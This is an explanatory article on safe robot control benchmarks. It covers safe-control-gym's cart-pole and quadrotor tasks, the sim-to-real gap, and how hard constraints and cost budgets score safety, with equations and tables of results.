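# Safe robot control benchmarks and the gap between simulation and hardware

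## What a safe robot control benchmark measures

A safe robot control benchmark is a set of simulated robot tasks, with fixed rules, on which researchers compare controllers. A controller turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to push a cart to keep the pole hinged on top of it upright, how fast to spin the rotors of a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) so that it follows a circle, or when to brake in traffic. Each task has a goal and some limits, such as a stretch of track that the cart must not leave. Researchers score a controller on both, because a quadrotor that never takes off would stay within its limits without doing its task. The best-known of these benchmarks appeared in the early 2020s, when machine-learned controllers had become good enough for engineers to want them on real machines but still came with few guarantees. Nearly all the scores come from simulators, and how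 well they predict performance on a physical robot is a separate, harder question.

### The control loop

Every robot on these benchmarks goes round the same loop many times a second. Sensors take a measurement, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, the robot moves, and the sensors measure again. For the cart with the pole, known as the cart-pole, the state of the robot is four numbers (the position and velocity of the cart, the angle and angular velocity of the pole) and the command is one number, the sideways force on the cart. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in three equations:

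$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k)$$

The index $k$ counts time steps. The state is $x$, the command is $u$, $f$ is the physics that takes the robot from one state to the next, and $w$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The sensors $h$ turn the state into a measurement $y$, with some noise $v$. The reference $r$ is the point or path that the robot should follow, and $\pi$ is the controller, called a policy in machine learning. The problem also includes a cost $J$, which grows as the robot does its task worse, and limits on states and commands, written as $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$.

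A benchmark fixes every symbol in that description except $\pi$. A physics simulator stands in for $f$ and serves as the plant, the engineering term for the system being controlled. The reference and the cost define the task, and $g$ specifies the limits. Perturbations enter through $w$ and $v$, or through random changes to the robot's mass or length. The benchmark's designers then choose the scores. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports three kinds: the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the typical distance between the robot and where it should be; the fraction of time the robot spends outside its limits; and the seconds of training data the controller needed to reach that performance.

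### Two ways to arrive at a controller

Control theory starts from a model, a set of equations for how the robot responds to commands, though its simplest controller, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, hardly needs one. PID adds up three corrections, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. A quadrotor that hovers too low gets more thrust at once, still more if it stays low (for example, because its battery is heavier than the designer assumed), and less as it climbs back towards its target height. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) relies more on a model. An engineer takes a linear model and a cost function made of squared errors and squared commands, and computes the feedback law that minimizes the cost. This law multiplies the deviation from the target by a fixed matrix to get the command. Most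 robots are not linear, so the engineer approximates the physics around one operating point, and the law works less well the further the robot moves from that point. PID and LQR, in their standard form, can't take account of limits on the robot's position, but model predictive control (MPC) can. At every step, a computer searches for the sequence of commands that gives the lowest predicted cost over a short future while keeping the predicted states inside the limits. It sends only the first command to the robot, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. This takes computing time, and the predictions can be no better than the model.

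Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from trial and error. The engineer writes a reward, a number for each step that is high when things go well, and an algorithm adjusts the policy, nowadays usually a neural network, so as to collect as much of it as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Early in training the commands are close to random. The usual algorithms on these benchmarks are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). Both train an "actor" network that produces the commands and a "critic" network that estimates how much reward will follow. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of trials, improves it by a deliberately small step, then discards the batch and collects a new one. SAC stores old trials and learns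 from them repeatedly. Its objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the commands, so that the policy does not stop exploring too soon. Neither algorithm uses a model of the robot or contains any safeguard against crossing a limit. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate what each family of methods can guarantee, and for RL of this kind they enter "none intrinsic".

In theory, control and reinforcement learning (RL) solve the same problem. A reward is a negative cost, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the control engineer's equations are equivalent to the Markov decision process, the formal setting of RL. Comparing the two was difficult for other reasons.

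### Why results from the two communities did not line up

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviews the control and reinforcement learning (RL) literatures to give them a common vocabulary. It describes any safe learning method as a way to produce a controller from prior knowledge and data. Control engineers rely mostly on prior knowledge, in the form of equations of motion and often a bound on their error, while RL researchers rely mostly on data.

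The review's own demonstration shows how much this matters. One of its controllers was GP-MPC, a form of MPC that learns the error of its model from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. It stabilised a simulated quadrotor after training on 80 seconds of data, even though the mass and moment of inertia in its starting model were 150% of the true values. Three versions of PPO, which had no starting model, each used more than nine hours of simulated time to train on balancing a cart-pole. The robots differ, so the ratio of roughly 400 is not a fair comparison of the methods. But it does show that ranking methods only by the data they use gives a very large advantage to one that starts with a physics model. If the ranking also counted the work of writing that model, the order might well change.

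The quality of the prior knowledge can also decide which method wins. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) collects earlier comparisons that show this. On adaptive cruise control, RL beat MPC when the model was badly wrong and roughly tied with it when the model was nearly right. On a cart with a pendulum, MPC won when researchers had identified the true parameters, but lost to RL once the error in its model passed a break-even point. A paper that reports only one of these conditions can therefore favor either method, depending on which condition it reports. Schulte and colleagues add that many RL papers don't include a model-based controller for comparison.

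Control and RL also used different objectives. A control engineer would typically score a cart-pole by squared deviations from the upright position and squared forces. The traditional RL reward is one point for every time step in which the pole's angle stays below a threshold. A policy that lets the pole sway just inside the threshold therefore gets the full RL reward but scores poorly by the engineer's measure. Yuan and colleagues found that PPO and SAC moved the cart-pole along quite different paths from LQR and GP-MPC, which they attributed partly to the different objectives and partly to different prior information.

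The word "safe" caused the most confusion because researchers used it for claims of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues sort these claims into three levels. At level III, the strongest, the robot is guaranteed to satisfy its constraints at every step. At level II, it satisfies them with a stated probability. At level I, the method only encourages the robot to satisfy them, for instance through a penalty in the cost function or a limit on the average total of violations. Methods that learn on top of a known robot model typically reach level II or III, while most safe RL is at level I. A controller that stays within its average limit can still hit a wall on a particular run and count as safe in the level I sense.

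Outside robotics, "safe" has a wider range of meanings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions. One requires that the system never enter a state that people have labelled unsafe. Another requires that it can return to any state it has visited from any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A drone that briefly drifts through a forbidden zone and comes back out violates the first requirement but may satisfy the second.

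Finally, the two research communities tested on different things. In the papers that Brunke and colleagues reviewed, researchers who learn the robot's dynamics relied heavily on abstract numerical examples with no recognisable robot. Those who build safety into RL used physics simulations and, quite often, grid worlds, in which a dot moves between squares. Many of the simulated RL tasks were deterministic and resembled no existing robot. Only a minority of researchers in either community released their code, so a reader who wanted to compare two methods frequently had to rebuild one of them from the paper. This has improved only partly. Schoellig and colleagues found that 38 of 182 papers from ten years of sessions on learning-based control at one major conference had released code. They are still asking for shared benchmarks that record prior knowledge, data, computing time and safety alongside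 task performance.

### The benchmarks, and why they run in simulation

Brunke and colleagues wanted environments that were simple enough for people to adopt, realistic enough to represent an actual robot, and usable for both control and RL. Safe-control-gym, from the same Toronto group, simulates a cart-pole and simplified quadrotors, and makes the equations of motion available to controllers that can use them. Bullet-Safety-Gym uses the same free physics engine, Bullet, for constrained RL tasks with simulated bodies ranging from a rolling ball to a drone. Google's Real-World RL suite takes familiar simulated robots and adds problems found in real installations, including delays, faulty sensors and physics that drifts. The safety environments for autonomous driving put a simulated car in traffic and penalize it for collisions and for leaving the road.

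All of these run in simulation because hardware trials are expensive and slow. In the review's nine-hour PPO experiment, every trial ended when the cart left its permitted range. On a real track, each of those endings would mean a collision and a manual reset, and they would happen constantly early in training because the algorithm learns by trying unvetted commands. A simulated crash damages nothing and needs no manual reset. Simulators also run faster than real time, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that current ones can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. The paper adds that simulated experiments are repeatable, which matters more for a benchmark than for training. Two laboratories can test their controllers against the same gust at the same point in a trial, which no one can arrange outdoors.

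Because simulation is convenient, reinforcement learning (RL) research has tended to stay there. Gu and colleagues judged in 2022 that most applications of RL were still only simulations that took no account of safety.

### The sim-to-real gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the physical one: how differently the two respond to the same command in the same state, and how differently their sensors read. The performance gap belongs to one particular controller. If $R(\pi)$ is the total reward that a controller $\pi$ can expect to collect, then

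$$G(\pi) = \left| R_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - R_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

For someone reading benchmark scores, the sim-to-real gap is this second quantity, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the robot. The formula is an incomplete measure of safety because it covers only reward. A quadrotor could track its circle equally well in simulation and on hardware, but clip a wall only on hardware. A safety benchmark needs to apply the same subtraction to constraint violations and keep the sign, because the dangerous case is when the robot commits more violations than the simulation predicted.

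The gap usually has mundane causes. Masses, inertias and friction coefficients are hard to measure, and some change as parts wear. Simulators tend to assume that a motor delivers the requested torque at once, while a real motor lags, has a dead zone around zero and drives gears with some play in them. Battery voltage drops under load, so the strongest commands fall short just when the robot needs them. Simple models don't capture turbulent air well. Simulated sensor noise is often constant in size and independent from one moment to the next, while real noise is correlated over time and depends on motion, temperature and surroundings. Messages between computer and robot arrive late or get lost. A simulator can pause until an MPC solver finishes, but a real quadrotor keeps falling while the solver runs. A control loop can also become unstable if it runs at a different rate on the robot than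 it did in training.

In a control loop these errors compound, because each command depends on a state that earlier errors have already shifted. When a policy is learned by maximizing reward, training will also exploit errors in the simulated physics that yield reward. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can score very well in simulation and be dangerous to the robot and to people nearby. They also observe that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a controller can transfer across a sizeable reality gap if its behaviour tolerates the differences.

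## safe-control-gym: its robots, tasks and interface

The three robots in safe-control-gym, a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, are much simpler than real ones, and the physics of each can be written in one to three lines of equations. Yuan and colleagues followed a 2015 editorial by J. P. How in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, which called for benchmark problems hard enough to expose flaws in a controller's design but simple enough that people can understand the comparison. Short equations also make it possible for the suite to supply them directly to a controller, which earlier safety benchmarks did not do.

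### The cart-pole

A cart of mass $m_c$ slides along a straight track, and a pole of mass $m_p$ and length $2l$ turns on a hinge attached to it. The state is $[x, \dot{x}, \theta, \dot{\theta}]$, with the pole's angle $\theta$ measured from the vertical, and the command is the sideways force $F$ on the cart. Without friction, and with $M$ for the total mass of cart and pole, the equations of motion that Yuan and colleagues use come down to

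$$M\ddot{x} = F - m_p l\,\ddot{\theta}\cos\theta + m_p l\,\dot{\theta}^2\sin\theta$$

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\ddot{\theta} = g\sin\theta - \ddot{x}\cos\theta$$

The term $g\sin\theta$ represents gravity pulling a leaning pole further over, which makes the upright position unstable. The term $-\ddot{x}\cos\theta$ means that the pole tips left when the cart accelerates right. A single force therefore has to both balance the pole and position the cart, and these goals conflict. To travel right with the pole up, the cart must first move slightly left so that the pole leans right, and then accelerate right.

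Control engineers call a system like this non-minimum phase. A controller can't find the right command simply by working backwards from the desired motion, because forcing the cart exactly along its desired path would make the pole fall over. The wrong-way start also matters for safety, because a cart near the right-hand end of its track has to move closer to that end before it can leave. A controller that uses the track right up to its limit may therefore be unable to bring the cart back without crossing that limit.

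Yuan and colleagues included the cart-pole because researchers in control and reinforcement learning (RL) have used it to showcase their methods since the mid-1980s.

### The quadrotors

The one-dimensional quadrotor only goes up and down. Its state is height and vertical velocity, $[z, \dot{z}]$, its command is the total thrust $T$ of the motors, and its equation of motion is

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T}{m} - g$$

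where $m$ is the drone's mass. This is a double integrator: thrust sets the acceleration, which adds up to velocity, which adds up to height. Nothing in the physics brings the drone back after an error. If the thrust is 1% above the drone's weight, the drone rises almost five metres in ten seconds. But the system is linear, so the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) needs no approximation here, and Yuan and colleagues suggest the plant for teaching.

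The two-dimensional quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and can tilt. Its state has six numbers, $[x, \dot{x}, z, \dot{z}, \theta, \dot{\theta}]$, where $\theta$ is now the pitch angle of the body. It has two commands, $T_1$ and $T_2$, the thrusts of the motor pairs on either side:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1 + T_2)}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = \frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1 + T_2)}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2 - T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}$$

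Here $I_{yy}$ is the moment of inertia about the pitch axis and $d$ is the lever arm of the motors, equal to the arm length divided by $\sqrt{2}$. To move sideways, the drone has to tilt by running one motor pair harder than the other, which turns part of its lift into sideways force. At a pitch of 30 degrees, it needs about 15% more thrust to hold its height. A linear model built around hovering replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ with 1, so it leaves out this loss of lift. The drone therefore tests how much a controller's performance drops when it treats a nonlinear robot as linear.

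A physical quadrotor can fly both of these restricted motions if its four motors cancel the forces and torques in the remaining directions. The equations omit air resistance and motor lag, so the thrust equals the command immediately.

### Two tasks and one cost

Each plant has two tasks, stabilisation and trajectory tracking. In stabilisation, the controller must bring the robot to an equilibrium and keep it there. The suite supplies the target state $x^{\text{ref}}$ and the command $u^{\text{ref}}$ that holds the robot there, which for a hovering drone is a thrust equal to its weight. In trajectory tracking, the controller must follow a moving target. A generator produces a circle, sine wave, figure of eight or square, and gives a reference state and command for every control step.

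One formula scores both tasks:

$$J^Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}})^T Q\,(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})^T R\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})$$

The first sum penalises errors in the state, and the second penalises using more or less force than the reference. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Because the errors are squared, being 20 centimetres off adds four times as much to the cost as being 10 centimetres off. LQR and model predictive control (MPC) minimise this cost directly. An RL agent maximises its negative, $J^R = -J^Q$, so both kinds of method can optimise the same objective. The traditional cart-pole reward is also available.

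The two problems share a formula but still differ. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), the suite's two standard RL algorithms, usually give later rewards less weight, and SAC adds its bonus for randomness. The agent also gets less information. Yuan and colleagues add the current target to the state it observes, because otherwise it could not know where on the circle it should be. They do not add the reference command, so the agent has to learn by trial that hovering takes a thrust equal to the drone's weight.

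### What the interface adds to Gym

Most RL code connects to its simulator through Gym, a Python interface that OpenAI released in 2016. Gym has two main calls. `reset` starts a new trial and returns the first observation. `step` takes a command, advances the simulation, and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the trial and a dictionary of any other information. PPO and SAC need only these outputs, which are all numbers or labels.

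MPC also needs equations that it can differentiate, because its solver must predict where each candidate sequence of commands would lead and compute in which direction to change the sequence. Yuan and colleagues wrote the equations in CasADi, an open-source tool that stores formulas as symbolic expressions and computes exact derivatives from them. In safe-control-gym, `reset` also returns the dynamics, the quadratic cost and any constraints in this form, along with the initial state and the references.

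At `reset`, an MPC controller reads the symbolic expressions and sets up an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the commands and predicted states over a short horizon. The cost becomes the objective, the dynamics link each predicted state to the one before, and the constraints become inequalities. Linear MPC first replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation, which makes the problem quicker to solve but the predictions less accurate. At every control step, the controller inserts the latest measured state, solves the problem, passes the first command to `step` and discards the returned reward.

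The RL agent also calls `reset` and `step`, but it does not use the equations. It runs the observation from `reset` through its neural network and passes the resulting command to `step`. It then stores the observation, command, reward and next observation, which its training algorithm uses to adjust the network. The dictionary from `step` also contains the current value of each constraint. Plain PPO and SAC cannot use those values, but a safe RL method can train on them.

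ecosyste.ms' *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* records the instructions for a drone competition built on safe-control-gym. At the start, a contestant's controller received the drone's nominal mass and inertia, the symbolic model and constraints, and the probability distributions of the random errors. At every step, it received the time, the observation and the constraint values. The reward and the end-of-trial flag were optional arguments, so a control engineer could ignore them.

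The symbolic model and the plant are separate. The Bullet physics engine moves the simulated robot, while the CasADi expressions describe what the controller's designer assumes about it beforehand. An experimenter can therefore give the controller a model with the wrong mass and see how well it performs. GP-MPC depends on this separation because it learns the error between the model and the plant. Some safety filters use both halves of the interface by checking an RL policy's commands against the symbolic model before they reach the robot.

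### Why earlier suites did not serve both sides

Yuan and colleagues compared their suite with three earlier ones: OpenAI's safety-gym, Google's Real-World RL suite and DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds. The table summarizes their comparison.

| | safe-control-gym | safety-gym | Real-World RL suite | AI Safety Gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Bullet | MuJoCo | MuJoCo | none |
| Robots | cart-pole, quadrotor | point, car, quadruped | humanoid, cart-pole and others | none |
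| Tasks | stabilisation, tracking | reach a goal, push, press a button | swing-up, walking and others | grid navigation |
| What varies | inertial parameters, initial state | initial state | inertial parameters, initial state | initial state, reward |
| Constraints on | state, command | state | state | state |
| Disturbances to | state, command, dynamics | adversaries only | state, command, reward | dynamics, adversaries |
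| Gym interface | yes | yes | no | no |
| Symbolic models | yes | no | no | no |

The last row matters most. Safety-gym and the Real-World RL suite both check constraints but return only the result. To run MPC on them, a control engineer would have to derive the robot's equations by hand and hope they matched the simulator.

Yuan and colleagues also chose the rows in this comparison. Their suite has the least variety of robots among the three that have any, probably largely because it uses symbolic models. Short, smooth equations like the ones above don't describe a walking robot well, because its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. The comparison also omits Bullet-Safety-Gym.

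### Speed, and the choice of simulation

Bullet advances the physics 1,000 times per simulated second. At that rate, one copy of the suite without graphics collects data 10 to 20 times faster than real time on a quad-core Mac. Later documentation by Yuan and colleagues gives speeds for each robot with a controller that acts 50 times a second, or once every 20 physics steps. With constraints and disturbances switched on, the cart-pole runs at about 22 times real time and the quadrotor at just under 8. The nine simulated hours that PPO needed to learn the cart-pole would take about 25 minutes, not counting network updates.

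The fine time step slows the simulation, which Yuan and colleagues accepted for the sake of fidelity. An older Bullet pendulum that updates its physics only 60 times a second runs at 158 times real time on the same machine.

safe-control-gym does not include a physical robot, in order to lower the barrier to entry and attract more people from both control and reinforcement learning. The paper grants that real-robot experiments matter eventually. A laboratory can take part without a drone, motion-capture system or safety net.

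### What has changed since 2022

The largest addition is a quadrotor that flies in all three dimensions. Its state has twelve numbers: position and velocity along three axes, three angles and three rotation rates. The 2022 competition used this quadrotor and connected it to the firmware of real drones. The controllers have changed less. A May 2025 copy of the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists eleven controllers and three safety filters. Most of these were already in the original paper, but the additions include DDPG, an older relative of SAC. Users can now install acados, a fast solver for MPC, and the code has moved from Gym to its maintained successor, Gymnasium.

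Yuan and colleagues released version 1.0.0 on 21 October 2024, and ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym* lists no newer release. They chose Bullet partly because MuJoCo, the physics engine behind most RL benchmarks, was not yet fully open source, though it is now. Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, judges Bullet's Python version slower and less accurate than MuJoCo, and notes that safe-control-gym has no built-in way to run thousands of copies on a graphics processor. Tayal is presenting a rival simulator, but the laboratory behind safe-control-gym has taken the same direction in its own new work.

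Crazyflow is a simulator for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports about 900 million physics steps per second on a consumer graphics card, compared with around 9,000 for safe-control-gym's quadrotor. Most of that difference comes from simulating huge numbers of drones in parallel, so a single trial does not run 100,000 times faster. But RL training can use the parallel data, and PPO learned in 1.6 seconds to track a slow figure of eight. Crazyflow also models how the motors respond to commands, which the equations above omit. It keeps safe-control-gym's central idea by also providing every physics model as CasADi equations for MPC. It simulates only drones, so it does not replace safe-control-gym's cart-pole.

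Researchers still use safe-control-gym's original robots. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on four of the benchmark's tasks: stabilisation and tracking for both the cart-pole and the two-dimensional quadrotor. The cart must stay within 20 centimetres of the centre of its track, and the quadrotor must stay above a minimum height. For legged robots, the paper uses another benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, because contact with the ground is much harder to represent with the linear models its method relies on.

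## Constraints as hard limits and as cost budgets

A benchmark designer can express a safety limit, such as an altitude ceiling for a drone, as an inequality that must hold at every step or as a cost that the simulator adds for each step above the ceiling, with a cap on the average total. Safe-control-gym uses inequalities and Bullet-Safety-Gym uses costs. A flight that briefly exceeds the ceiling violates the inequality but can still stay within the cost cap.

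### Limits at every step

In safe-control-gym, each constraint is a function of the state and the command that must stay at or below zero from the first step to the last:

$$c^j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } i \in \{0, \dots, L\}$$

The index $j$ numbers the constraints. Yuan and colleagues provide three forms. A bounded constraint keeps a quantity between two values. For example, a cart stays within 20 centimetres of the centre if $x - 0.2 \le 0$ and $-x - 0.2 \le 0$. A linear constraint limits a weighted sum, as when $T_1 + T_2 - T_{\max} \le 0$ limits the total thrust of a quadrotor. A quadratic constraint can describe a round region, such as $x^2 + z^2 - 4 \le 0$, which keeps a drone within two metres of the origin. Each form can apply to states, commands or both.

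The controller receives the formula, so it can calculate before acting whether a command would break the limit. But the formula doesn't stop the simulated robot from breaking the limit if the controller miscalculates.

A controller can also satisfy the inequality now and be unable to avoid violating it later. A drone one centimetre below its ceiling and climbing at two metres per second is within its limit, but it would rise another 20 centimetres even with its motors off. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent a violation. To respect a hard limit, a controller has to avoid unrecoverable states as well as forbidden ones, which requires either a model or a learned estimate of what will happen next.

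### A budget for accumulated cost

Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the simulator returns a cost $c$ in addition to the reward $r$, and the policy should solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(x_t,u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(x_t,u_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many trials. The cost is zero when no constraint is violated and positive otherwise, so unlike the function in safe-control-gym, it does not indicate when a limit is near.

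The usual numbers come from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which assigned a cost of 1 to every unsafe step and set a budget of 25 for trials of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be unsafe for 2.5% of the time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei preferred a budget to a penalty subtracted from the reward because a designer can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. *SGPC* (2026) still uses 25 as the default on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to the 2019 benchmark, though it also tests budgets of 15 and 5.

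A cost doesn't require an equation, only a simulator that can detect the unsafe event, so it also works for collisions with oddly shaped obstacles. However, a policy with no other information has to violate the limit to learn where it is.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four robot bodies with four tasks to make 16 environments. The Ball rolls on a plane under a two-dimensional force. The Car, based on a small racing car from MIT, takes a wheel speed and a steering angle. The Drone, based on the AscTec Hummingbird research quadrotor, takes a target speed for each of its four rotors. The Ant has four legs with two motorised joints each. Trials last 250 steps for the Ball, 500 for the Car and the Drone, and 1,000 for the Ant.

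| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Budget per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | moving fast, clockwise, near the edge of a circle | leaving the zone between two boundaries | 25 |
| Run | running along an avenue | crossing its side boundaries, or exceeding a speed limit | 25 |
| Reach | approaching and entering a series of goal zones | touching obstacles, some solid and some not | 10 (Ant: 25) |
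| Gather | collecting green apples | touching red bombs | 0.2 |

Gronauer tested five policy-gradient algorithms, the family that PPO belongs to. Each update adjusts the policy's network in the direction that should raise the return, the total reward per trial. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that caps how far each update can move the policy, ignored costs and showed how much return was available without them. The other four build on it:

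- TRPO-L maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(H(\pi) - d)$, where $J$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ is a price on cost. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.
- Primal-dual optimisation (PDO) also learns a price, and uses it to weigh the direction that raises reward against the direction that lowers cost.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) computes the price afresh at every update.
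- Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes a step that ignores the constraint, then moves the policy back to the nearest one that should satisfy it.

Unconstrained TRPO incurred costs of 2.5 to 39 times the budget, so the costs do conflict with the tasks. TRPO-L outperformed the other three constrained algorithms in 10 of the 16 environments. The results were uneven, as those for the Drone show. Each cell gives the return as a percentage of TRPO's, then the cost as a percentage of the budget, so a second number above 100% is a failure.

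| Drone task | TRPO | TRPO-L | CPO | PDO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 100% / 510% | 75% / 93% | 43% / 99% | 80% / 56% | 5% / 93% |
| Gather | 100% / 320% | 63% / 71% | 51% / 92% | 38% / 81% | 29% / 85% |
| Reach | 100% / 263% | 21% / 90% | 8% / 121% | 10% / 90% | 1% / 84% |
| Run | 100% / 1,840% | 18% / 160% | 35% / 96% | 18% / 572% | 29% / 101% |

Many of the passing costs are just under the budget. CPO's Drone counts as safe on the Run task with an average cost of about 24 per trial. It uses nearly all of its budget because violations within the budget carry no penalty and increase its reward. By contrast, no constrained algorithm got more than 4% of the unconstrained return with the Car on Reach, and those policies mostly stayed within budget by barely doing the task.

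These figures are also close to a best case because, for each constrained algorithm and environment, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings, averaged each over four random seeds, and reported the one with the highest return among those within budget. No combination kept costs down reliably across all the tasks. Gronauer also reports that all the algorithms struggled to stay within budget consistently across random seeds, that the Lagrangian methods (those with a learned penalty weight) tended to oscillate around the budget, and that none of the algorithms got through training without violations. The scores ignore violations during training, on the assumption that training happens in a simulator and only the finished policy goes onto a robot. Gronauer concludes that algorithms of this type may be unsuitable for learning on a physical robot, where the constraints must hold throughout.

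Gronauer has since archived the code, which last changed in July 2023, and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. The tasks survive in datasets of recorded trials. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a new method on the eight Circle and Run environments with a cost budget of 10 instead of the original 25, so its pass/fail results aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

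### One flight under different rules

Suppose a drone flies for 250 steps and is above its ceiling for 10 of them. Its score in safe-control-gym would be 4%, the share of steps in violation. If each step above the ceiling has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25, the flight passes with a total cost of 10. Under a zero-violation rule, it fails at the first step above the ceiling.

The choice of budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose controller A flies like that every time and earns a return of 100, while controller B flies lower, never touches the ceiling and earns 80. Gronauer ranks controllers that meet the budget above those that do not, and ranks those that meet it by return. A ranks first with a budget of 25 because both controllers meet it and A has the higher return, but B ranks first with a budget of zero because only B meets it.

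Whether a drone stays within a cost budget also depends on the length of the flight. A drone that is above the ceiling for 4% of the time accumulates a cost of 20 in 500 steps and 40 in 1,000, so with the same budget of 25 it passes the shorter test and fails the longer one. A budget can also be too tight to separate good methods from bad ones. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a single budget of 20 across Safety-Gymnasium tasks, returns on two of them fell to near zero for every method.

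The budget applies to an average, which also doesn't show how violations are spread over flights. Controller C stays below the ceiling in nine flights out of ten and spends 200 steps above it in the tenth. Its average cost is 20, so it passes, as does A with 10. A is the better choice for limiting total time above the ceiling, but C is better for limiting how many flights break it at all, since 10% of its flights do, compared with 100% of A's. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety rules in robotics naturally cap the probability of any violation during a trial, which is not equivalent to capping expected cost.

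The two are related by an inequality that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

If the average number of unsafe steps per flight is at most 0.1, then at most 10% of flights can contain one. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability that a flight contains an unsafe step by 25, and a probability never exceeds 1. Of the budgets in Bullet-Safety-Gym, only the 0.2 for Gather is small enough to give a useful bound.

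A designer can also turn a budget into a limit at every step by tracking how much remains. After its 10 steps above the ceiling, the drone has 15 left, so the controller rules out any command that would make it impossible to finish the flight with at most 15 more steps above the ceiling. Brahmanage and Kumar build a learning method on this idea. Subtracting costs as they occur works when the robot's motion is fully predictable, but they show that with random disturbances the controller has to track a different quantity to keep the guarantee.

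These counts all treat a drone one centimetre above the ceiling the same as one a metre above it. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has a height cost that grows as the robot rises further past the threshold. Safe-control-gym's constraint function also measures how far the robot is past the limit, but the share of time in violation discards this information.

### Which rule for which hazard

Hard limits suit physical bounds that the engineer knows in advance, such as a roof, the end of a track, or the maximum thrust of a motor. The first violation may be a crash, which good behaviour afterwards can't make up for. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with certainty usually bring more safety but less reward than constraints on an average.

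Budgets suit costs that add up and that people would willingly accept in exchange for better performance, such as motor wear, noise or brief speeding. A zero-violation rule here would sacrifice useful performance to prevent something harmless. The right budget depends on the application, and both CRAX and the Real-World RL suite let the experimenter adjust how strict the constraints are.

Neither hard limits nor cost budgets protect against a hazard that nobody specified. A drone can always stay below its altitude limit and still fly into a cable that no inequality or cost covers. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained RL only moves the problem, since a mistake in a cost function can make a robot unsafe just as a mistake in a reward can. They answer that costs, like rewards, can be learned from human data, and that a rule against hitting people carries over from one task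 to the next, unlike a reward for assembling a particular product.

### Simulating the damage

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, for household robot arms. It computes harm from the simulated physics, so designers do not have to write new costs for every task. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. At each step, the software reads contact forces, temperatures and liquid from the simulator and subtracts damage. An object at 0 is completely ruined. If an object has several parts, its health is the lowest health among them.

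For mechanical damage, the software splits each contact force into a component along the part's acceleration, which is large in a drop or a knock, and a component across it, which is large when the part is squeezed but can't move away. With $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$ as the totals over all contacts, the damage in one step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0\right)$$

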